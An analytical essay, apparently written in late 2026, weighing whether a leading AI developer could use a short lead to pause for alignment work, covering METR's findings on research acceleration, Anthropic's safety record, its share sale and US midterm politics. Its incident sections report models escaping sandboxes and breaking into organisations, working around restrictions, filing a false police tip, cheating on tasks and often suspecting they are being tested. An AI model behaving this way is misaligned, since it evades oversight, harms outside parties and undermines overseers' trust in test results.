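| Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, February 2026 | About 2 to 3 months | METR's time horizons for two public models |
| Anthropic's lead when it wants to pause | Under 1 month | CA23's forecast |
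| US developers ahead of Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei's estimate |

At the current doubling time, Amodei's range means the best American models handle tasks 3 to 10 times as long as the best Chinese ones. That gap matters even if every American company behaves well, because many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them without the developer's safeguards.

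None of these figures gives Google's distance from Anthropic, but for Plan C, Google's willingness to pause matters at least as much. If OpenAI and Google both joined, the time available might grow from weeks to something closer to Amodei's 6 to 12 months. Meta could shorten that time again, since Zuckerberg has rejected a coordinated slowdown.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

A company could also build a lead by improving faster than everyone else. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating whether AI had sped up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team looked at performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its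 previous pace. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

The factor of two is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and then continued at its old speed.

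Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could accelerate other developers. A company following Plan C should do this to protect its lead, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement about how fast the leader is moving.

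The lead a company gains by doubling its pace depends on how much its rivals speed up. Suppose Anthropic and a rival were level in October 2025, and only Anthropic then doubled its pace. After a year, Anthropic would have made two years' progress at the old rate, and the rival would need another year to reach the same point. Nobody in this debate thinks Anthropic is a year ahead of OpenAI, so OpenAI has presumably accelerated as well. Cotra and Denain's figures show OpenAI's pretraining loss falling about seven times as fast after early 2026 as before, which also suggests that it accelerated.

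The acceleration could still compound. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In that case, a month's lead could grow into far more than a 1.2-fold difference, because the leader would be using its better models to improve its next ones.

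Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure. He breaks the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The METR report made him think the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, but he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold up the second. He now considers it much more likely that AI will soon automate its own research, but only moderately more likely that a runaway process will follow.

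### What would tell a company to stop?

Anthropic already has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

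Anthropic's earlier reports show how hard it is to tell. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

In August, the public version of the next report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15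 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR published that judgement almost four months after the date of the models it covered, a delay longer than most estimates of Anthropic's lead. A company following Plan C would need to make the same kind of judgement within days, probably while rivals' employees and its own investors asked what it had found.

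Even if a company could measure this sort of threshold perfectly, it would learn how fast it is approaching dangerous AI, but not whether the model it has just trained is still under control. Crossing the threshold also needn't lead to a pause, because Anthropic's current scaling policy no longer commits the company to pause unilaterally.

### What fits into one, three or twelve months

In a month, a company could test its newest model for known kinds of misbehaviour and tighten its containment. A month would be too short for an outside investigation like METR's, which took 11 weeks just to estimate how fast research was going. Three months would allow one such investigation, with about two weeks left to act on the results.

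Anthropic's record on its own safety projects gives some idea of what twelve months might allow. On 19 February 2026 it set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system. The project took seven and a half months, but it had a clear goal and Anthropic already had a technical approach in mind. It also dealt with misuse by people, which is a different problem from a model's own goals.

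A company could prepare much of this work before the pause. *The Checklist* (2024), written by the leader of a technical safety research group at Anthropic, sets out the main goals that the company or a similar developer would need to meet for broadly superhuman AI to go well, and covers a period of years. If most of the list is done by the time the lead has to be used, three months might be enough for the rest.

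Some people think the remainder could take more than a decade. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* gives a 15 per cent chance that aligning superintelligence will require a pause of ten years or more. Its author discussed this with Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, who put the chance at about 5 per cent. They agreed that the number was a crux, since someone who believes 15 per cent has much more reason to doubt Plan C. No lead in the table above comes close to ten years, so in that scenario the plan fails however well the company uses its time.

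### Pressure to end the pause early

A company may not be able to use all the months of its lead. Calvin criticizes Anthropic for compute deals worth $500 billion, which Amodei describes as ordinary business that predates his call for a slower pace. Deals on that scale make sense if revenue keeps growing quickly. A company that stopped improving its models could keep selling the old ones, but it would start to lose customers as rivals caught up, just when the alignment work was supposed to be producing results. Anthropic has also had to answer to public shareholders since November.

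Calvin also objected to an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. But people who believe that claim would find it hardest to continue a pause in its last weeks, when a rival is about to catch up and each extra day of testing could put them in second place.

Theft could end the pause at once. A thief who stole the weights of a model that its developer was still studying would have the leader's capabilities without its safeguards. Tight secrecy lowers this risk, but it also keeps out independent researchers who might notice that the alignment work has gone wrong. Government officials who learned that a foreign rival was two months behind might also press for the paused system to be used for defence before anybody had finished testing it.

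### Could automated researchers make a short lead enough?

These timescales all assume that people do most of the work, which Cotra's analysis suggests is no longer true. She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic improvements. To double the pace of overall progress through algorithms alone, a company would have to improve them perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing power matter about equally in finding those improvements, and only labour increases, then labour has to grow by the square of that speedup, or roughly four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

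She compares a tenfold increase to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. On that comparison, a one-month lead would give researchers ten months of work, and a twelve-month lead would give them the ten years that the pessimists worry about.

In Cotra's simple model, if computing power stayed fixed, ten times the labour would produce only about 3.2 times the progress (the square root of ten), so three months of work would yield nine or ten months' progress. But a company that paused its capabilities research would have many spare chips. If it also gave alignment researchers ten times their usual computing power, their progress would be ten times faster under the same formula. This seems to be the best argument for Plan C, because it suggests that alignment research could speed up during a pause by more than capabilities research has sped up so far.

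It works only if the rest of the research can keep pace. Thomas Kwa, whose modelling assumptions some of his colleagues at METR reject, points out that writing more code doesn't produce proportionally more research when other work is the bottleneck. If coding takes half of a project's time, even instant coding only doubles the project's speed. Anthropic compared its automated system with bug bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September, or 144 of the project's 229 days. If those bounties had to run in full and everything else went ten times faster, the project would still have taken about five months.

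It is also unclear how much of the speed-up applies to alignment. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. METR tried tasks that call for more judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees considered none of the results useful, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment researchers spend much of their time designing tests and judging arguments about things nobody can yet measure, so these failures are more relevant to Plan C than coding scores are.

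Those results may not last. Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and Plan C would use the best models available when the pause began rather than today's. But the people in charge would still have to check the research before the lead ran out, and a misaligned model might have deliberately put mistakes in it.

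## Whether Anthropic is the more responsible developer

Under Plan C, the leading company's own managers decide whether its alignment research is good enough to act on. Supporters therefore need that company to be responsible, and they usually have Anthropic in mind. They rarely define "responsible", though a company can be open about the dangers and its test results without being careful with its models, and vice versa.

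Five questions seem most useful for judging a company that may one day control a dangerous system. Has it made safety promises that it can't easily drop? Can outsiders check its work? Does it disclose its failures? How do its models behave in tests? Has it given up money, or part of its lead, for safety? The answers bear on whether Anthropic is better than OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on whether it is good enough that people should help it lead. Many of its critics would say it is better than the other two but not good enough to justify that help.

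### One step up the grading scale

The latest independent comparison is the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Seven outside experts graded nine companies and put Anthropic first overall and in five of six areas, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), a Spanish summary, lists overall grades of C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta, and failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

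Anthropic is therefore one step above its two closest rivals, and all three are far above xAI. On these grades, keeping xAI out of the lead would matter much more than having Anthropic lead instead of Google. Even the best grade is poor, and AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry as a whole fails to deal with existential threats.

The index covers areas such as transparency, safety frameworks and governance, which are largely about what a company publishes and promises. It came out in early July, about a week before Hugging Face announced that an AI had attacked it, so the experts graded both OpenAI and Anthropic without knowing about the summer's escapes.

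The panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". Krishan describes a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran that killed around 120 girls. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that even such a use wouldn't cross the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues in its *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from the systems it already sells. Someone who shares her view might not consider Anthropic responsible even if it were the company most likely to prevent an AI takeover.

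### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's claim to be different once rested heavily on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules first published in September 2023. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the policy's central promise was to pause development if Anthropic's models became too capable for the company to keep safe.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. The current version (2026) describes the company's old commitment as reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

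Anthropic's reason is the same as the one behind Plan C, that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between keeping the promise and staying competitive.

Several weaker commitments remain. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the goals aren't hard commitments, although missing one would, in Anthropic's words, "reflect poorly" on the company. Anthropic also commits to meeting the industry-wide standards when it can be confident that other relevant developers are meeting them too.

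In Version 3.0, Anthropic promised to hold to the stricter standard alone if it had a significant lead, which is roughly what Plan C needs. But it made no such promise for the case where a strong rival with weaker safeguards is close behind. CA23 expects Anthropic to be less than a month ahead when it wants to pause, and it isn't obvious that a month would count as significant.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke a binding contract. It is less helpful to people who took jobs there, or recommended them, because they thought the company had bound itself. Since Anthropic can still revise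 the policy, it could also drop its promise about a significant lead.

Anthropic (2026) made clear in an April update that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, which nobody had doubted. The worry is whether it would pause under pressure, and a promise to do so would have helped ease that worry.

Anthropic's rivals have not done better. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. OpenAI has since added safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November document describing its September pause, introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

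This resembles Anthropic's current recommendation for the industry, which requires a developer to make "a strong argument" that its system won't cause a catastrophe. Under either approach, the company that wants to proceed also judges whether its own argument is strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Until third parties have that power, each of the three companies can rewrite any of its own safety rules.

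### Who can check, and who can talk

Anthropic does better on outside scrutiny. It gave METR enough access to disagree with it, and METR published its doubts about the evidence in the company's risk reports and about whether the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR's study of research speed is heavily redacted, so it offers outsiders limited reassurance. Anthropic decides which passages would help a competitor, and it also has an interest in hiding embarrassing ones.

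Anthropic has tried to reduce that conflict. Since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary of a critic's case on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the trust and the board weak, opaque and open to influence from investors. If the trust ever asked for a review that management didn't want, that would be good evidence against the critic's view.

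Government testers have had less regular access. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute did test an early version of Mythos 5.2. A regulator with legal powers would not have to rely on the company to offer access.

OpenAI has also agreed to let evaluators work inside the company, but a dispute with its staff makes it harder to judge how openly the evaluators will be able to work. On 9 October it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling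 sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, but said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

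Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, an employee who finds something alarming may now hesitate to tell an evaluator, and evaluators who work inside the company still rely on staff to explain where to look.

After Coxon resigned, Hubinger and Marks publicly backed much of his warning while still working at Anthropic. That suggests more tolerance of dissent, although they discussed the danger in general, not confidential material. The company's older record is worse. According to the forum summary, it put concealed clauses in severance agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising it, and backed off only after the public criticised OpenAI for something similar.

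### Late discoveries

Both companies disclosed serious failures in the summer and autumn, and both had been slow to notice them. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* recounts that OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for several days in July before the company realised. Anthropic only investigated whether its own models had ever escaped after that incident. It found that several had broken into three organisations from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and that the first break-in was in April. Anthropic therefore missed its first escape for about three months, and might have missed it for longer without OpenAI's more conspicuous one.

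On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), about Claude's behaviour on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and other reports describe a two-month delay, which the police called "unacceptable", before Anthropic detected and reported the tip. The tip was marked as spam and seems to have done little harm. The delay is more worrying than the tip, because a company following Plan C would have weeks, or at best a few months, to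 find out whether a much cleverer model was under control.

Anthropic's first explanation of the escapes is also among the charges that Calvin made in October and that Mowshowitz lists. In a letter, the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. A misconfigured sandbox explains how a model could reach the internet, but not why it broke into something once it got there.

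Attackers can also get in through people. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192* that friendly hackers testing Anthropic's security got into its internal Slack through weaknesses in other companies' software. OpenAI also relies on Slack, so this doesn't count in OpenAI's favour.

Google DeepMind has fewer reported incidents, but this is hard to interpret. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed in California against five frontier developers, names Google as a defendant, but the specific incidents in its introduction involve models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google may have contained its models better, or it may have searched its records less thoroughly. Anthropic found its own models' escapes only when it looked for them, so a company shouldn't automatically be judged more responsible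 because it has no reported incidents.

### Better behaviour, by models that suspect a test

The recent test results are encouraging on their face. Anthropic puts its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and checks whether they use credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives these figures:

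| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate for the Mythos models fell by more than 90 per cent, and Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the newest one as low, but Opus 5.5 already showed nearly all of that improvement. A rate of 3.1 per cent is still about one scenario in 32, which would be a lot for a company running thousands of agents if real conditions were as tempting as the test.

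A bigger problem is that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In a UK AI Security Institute test reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. If a model nearly always suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test may reflect good goals or only caution.

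These results also can't show that Anthropic is ahead of anyone, because they compare Claude models with each other. CA23 thinks Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's in ordinary use, and the Center for AI Safety noted in July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was particularly prone to cheating on tasks. That gives Anthropic some advantage, at least as of the summer. The evidence would be more convincing if one outside group ran the same containment test on every company's best model.

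### What restraint has cost

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Some people suspected a marketing exercise, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The gain in finding flaws was less clear.

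The restriction cost Anthropic sales. The Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it, since version 3.0 had no threshold for hacking, though OpenAI and Google both still treated hacking as one of the main dangers to test for. So Anthropic can show restraint without a rule forcing it to. But the decision depended on the judgement of current managers, so it is a poor guide to what they or their successors will do when more money is at stake.

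The restraint was also short-lived. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) reported that on 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, the first public model in the same class as a system it had called too dangerous for general use two months earlier. It had added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Within days, according to the Center for AI Safety, the US government ordered restrictions on Fable, evidently wanting more caution than the company had shown.

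Amodei's reply to Calvin listed other sacrifices. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on AI transparency, when regulation was unpopular, and says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It put strict filters on its models' answers about biology, refused to sell to companies based in China, clashed with the US Department of War, and gave 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He admits that a cynic could find a selfish motive for each. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices cost the company a substantial amount, but thinks other legitimate considerations left it little choice in several cases.

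OpenAI's two pauses delayed its own training too, and according to Altman and Brockman, the second hurt it competitively. Both companies have given up a few weeks at various times, but neither has yet accepted a loss that changed who was ahead.

### After the share sale

Such a loss became harder to accept on 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Hiscott and Hendrycks say the public offering was the largest ever and raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the shares sold for $83 each and closed 17 per cent higher on the first day. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's value had fallen from about $1.76 trillion towards $1 trillion by 28 November.

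Private investors also want profits, but they can't react to a safety decision within minutes. Employees who own shares can now see how a delay affects their savings. Anthropic also has more than 5,000 employees, and many of the newer ones didn't join for the founders' reasons. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports critics' view that the listing will test whether the company really puts safety ahead of commercial success.

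One advantage of the listing for outsiders is that securities law requires a company to tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic's prospectus warned of catastrophic or existential risks and disclosed how close the company might be to its own threshold for automated research. The company would face legal penalties for misleading investors about either, but may not for misleading readers of a voluntary risk report.

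Anthropic announced its six-week training delay eleven days after the shares began trading, and the share price rose. This is the first evidence since the sale that public shareholders will tolerate a short delay they think is good for the company, but it doesn't show how they would react to a six-month delay that lost customers to OpenAI.

### Better than its rivals, or good enough?

The listing also united the critics behind the MisAnthropic Statement. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the three charges the Center for AI Safety made when it announced the statement: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

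The second charge is accurate, by the company's own account. However, *The MisAnthropic Statement* goes too far in saying that Anthropic "quietly weakened" its pledges, because Anthropic announced the February rewrite and explained it in public. Amodei denies that the company lobbies against safety and cites SB 53, while Calvin cites a draft bill that would have overridden many state laws. The first charge is the most uncomfortable. A company can consistently believe that self-improving AI is dangerous and that it should be the first to build it, but once it has sold shares on that basis, investors will expect the company to build it.

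None of these charges implies that OpenAI or Google is safer. The signatories say that Anthropic "and its rivals" are racing, and single out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Anthony Aguirre, who runs it, both signed four months after Anthropic ranked first in the institute's index. Independent experts assigned the grades, but someone could accept them and still sign without contradiction. Mowshowitz, who is not a listed signatory, holds much the same view, that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment".

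The number of signatories is weak evidence of how common this view is, because some of them want AI built as fast as possible and presumably object to Anthropic for other reasons.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. That could be true even if Anthropic is the most careful company. Suppose Anthropic has a 50 per cent chance of building superintelligence first and, if it does, a 20 per cent chance of losing control of it, while a rival's chances are 20 per cent and 40 per cent. Anthropic would be half as likely as the rival to lose control of a superintelligence it built first, but its overall chance of causing disaster would be higher, at 10 per cent compared with 8 per cent.

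With the same invented numbers, help that raises Anthropic's chance of being first by 5 points, at the rival's expense, lowers the overall risk by 1 point. If the help also speeds up the race enough to add more than 1 point of risk, it does more harm than good. If the rival would lose control only 25 per cent of the time, the benefit shrinks to a quarter of a point. Supporters of helping Anthropic lead therefore have to show that it is safer by a wide margin, and a grade of C+ against a competitor's C is not enough to show that.

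The evidence favours Anthropic over OpenAI on outside scrutiny and, less certainly, on model behaviour. On that evidence, neither company does well on binding commitments or on noticing its own failures. There is too little evidence to rank Google confidently on most of the five questions. Anthropic's advantages matter more if operational excellence is most of what alignment requires. Mowshowitz thinks the outlook is grim for everyone if alignment requires far more than that.

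## What the midterm results changed for AI law

A federal law could slow Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the same time, however careful each company is. If Congress seems likely to pass one, a careful company has less reason to race, since its American rivals would soon have to slow down too. The Democrats' victory on 3 November made some kind of AI law more likely. But a law halting frontier training would go far beyond what most candidates promised, and President Trump could veto it.

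### What Democrats can pass

By 4 December, Democrats had won 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173, the largest majority for either party since the 1990 elections (Lee, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, 2026). Louisiana will fill the last two seats in runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026), so Democrats will finish with 260 to 262. They will also have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who caucus with them (Stevenson, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*).

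| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate after that | 51 | None |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 28 to 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

A filibuster lets a minority of senators prolong debate to prevent a vote. Democrats need only four Republicans to end one, but Sarah Binder of the Brookings Institution told Stevenson that a bill written to win those four might have to move so far towards Republicans that it attracted a dozen or more, because few senators are near the political centre. With twelve Republicans, the bill would have 68 votes, enough to override a veto in the Senate. A moderate testing law might therefore survive a Trump veto if about 30 House Republicans also backed it, but a halt that appealed only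 to Democrats would not get past a filibuster.

Trump's term runs until 20 January 2029. In *The AI backlash needs a plan*, the technology columnist Casey Newton (2026), whose fiancé works at Anthropic, writes that most industry leaders think hugely powerful AI may arrive within two years. If they are right, Trump will be able to veto legislation for nearly all of the period when a pause would matter most.

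Democrats don't need the president's signature to investigate. From January, their committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, promised before the election to bring AI chief executives before Congress. A committee could demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report on the company's research speed. That evidence would help legislators judge how soon they need to act, though demanding it wouldn't slow any company down.

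### The data centre votes

The clearest results about AI came from 41 local measures in ten states, all concerning data centres, which house the computers companies use to train and run their models. The side opposing development won 40 of them. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures restricting data centres or expressing opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for data centres and other developments.

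Ohio held 21 of the votes on data centre measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists four Ohio communities that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned all data centres. Illinois held seven votes, some of them on non-binding advisory questions.

These communities aren't a fair sample of the country, since someone in each cared enough to get the question onto the ballot. But polls have found similar opposition among the wider public. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones.

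States have more power than towns to restrict data centres. New York had already become the first state to impose a moratorium on them, as Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported in August. Democrats then won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after taking a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Gina Hinojosa, who beat Greg Abbott in Texas, campaigned for an immediate moratorium.

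The morning after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in US data centre capacity, a figure that Hashim quotes. If a company planned to double its computing capacity in 12 months and a moratorium blocked 45 per cent of the addition, it would have 1.55 times its present capacity after a year. At that rate, it would need about 22 months to double.

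That would be a substantial delay, but the company could keep training on the computers it has. It could also build elsewhere. Newton expects AI companies to move their data centres to other states, other countries or even space. A moratorium might also change which company leads, by helping those that had already built what they needed and hurting those still waiting for permission, regardless of how careful each was.

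### Why 56 per cent and half a per cent can both be right

Pollsters got wildly different answers when they measured how much AI mattered to voters.

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in the vote | 56% |
| NBC, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the US | 3% chose AI |
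| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the vote | 1% chose AI |
| Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in deciding the vote, as a free choice | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |

The exit poll let voters name several issues as major factors, while the others made them pick one. The same voters can produce very different figures under the two formats. If all ten people in a group call prices a major factor in their vote and six also name data centres, data centres score 60 per cent. If all ten then choose prices as their single most important issue, data centres score zero.

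The published results fit this explanation. Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more than 56 per cent of voters cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. More than 12 per cent must therefore have cited both corruption and AI, and the real overlap was probably much larger. In the Times/Siena poll, AI tied for 19th place, while the economy came first with 22 per cent.

Voters also report some of the same worry under different issues. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that people mainly dislike data centres because they might raise electricity prices. A voter angry about an electricity bill could choose "cost of living" if asked to pick one issue, then agree that data centres were a major factor. The exit poll also combined data centres with AI, so it can't distinguish that voter from one who fears human extinction.

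These figures don't show how many people voted differently because of AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they mainly voted for Republicans. Reason argues that the issue mattered a lot, but reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, making it harder for Democrats to stand out.

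Newsweek found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records favourable to the AI industry. But congressional Republicans as a group already leaned towards supporting data centres. Without knowing how many Republicans with similar records kept their seats, you can't tell whether the records hurt the candidates who lost or they simply lost in a bad year for their party.

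Campaign staff apparently thought AI could win votes. Hashim and colleagues report that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its messaging for almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics Democrats spent advertising money on. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

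Voters who don't rank AI first may still want Congress to act on it. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election. According to Mills, Cygnal's founder said respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

But a crackdown could mean higher taxes or stricter rules on electricity use, and someone who wants a crackdown may still oppose a law that helps China catch up. The answer suggests that a politician could support tougher rules for AI companies without much risk, but not that many voters would punish a politician who failed to deliver a slowdown.

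### Four kinds of restriction

Voters who want to restrict AI companies may want quite different laws, and the election results provide much more evidence of voters' views on some of these laws than on others.

| Restriction | What it would do | Evidence from the election |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data centres | Restrict where, or how much, companies can build | Direct and strong, from 40 of 41 local votes |
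| Transparency rules | Make developers disclose safety plans, tests or incidents | Indirect, from the victories of some politicians who had worked on AI laws |
| Licensing or testing | Make developers pass tests or get approval for their strongest models | Indirect, from general support for tougher oversight |
| A halt to frontier training | Stop developers from making more capable models | Very little |

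The best evidence that the midterms mattered for AI transparency law is that Scott Wiener of California won a House seat. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) describes his AI transparency legislation as the centre of a fight that divided the industry. Manny Rutinel, who also won, sponsored what Curi calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill, in Colorado. Their victories bring people who have written AI laws into Congress, but don't show that voters chose them for that reason.

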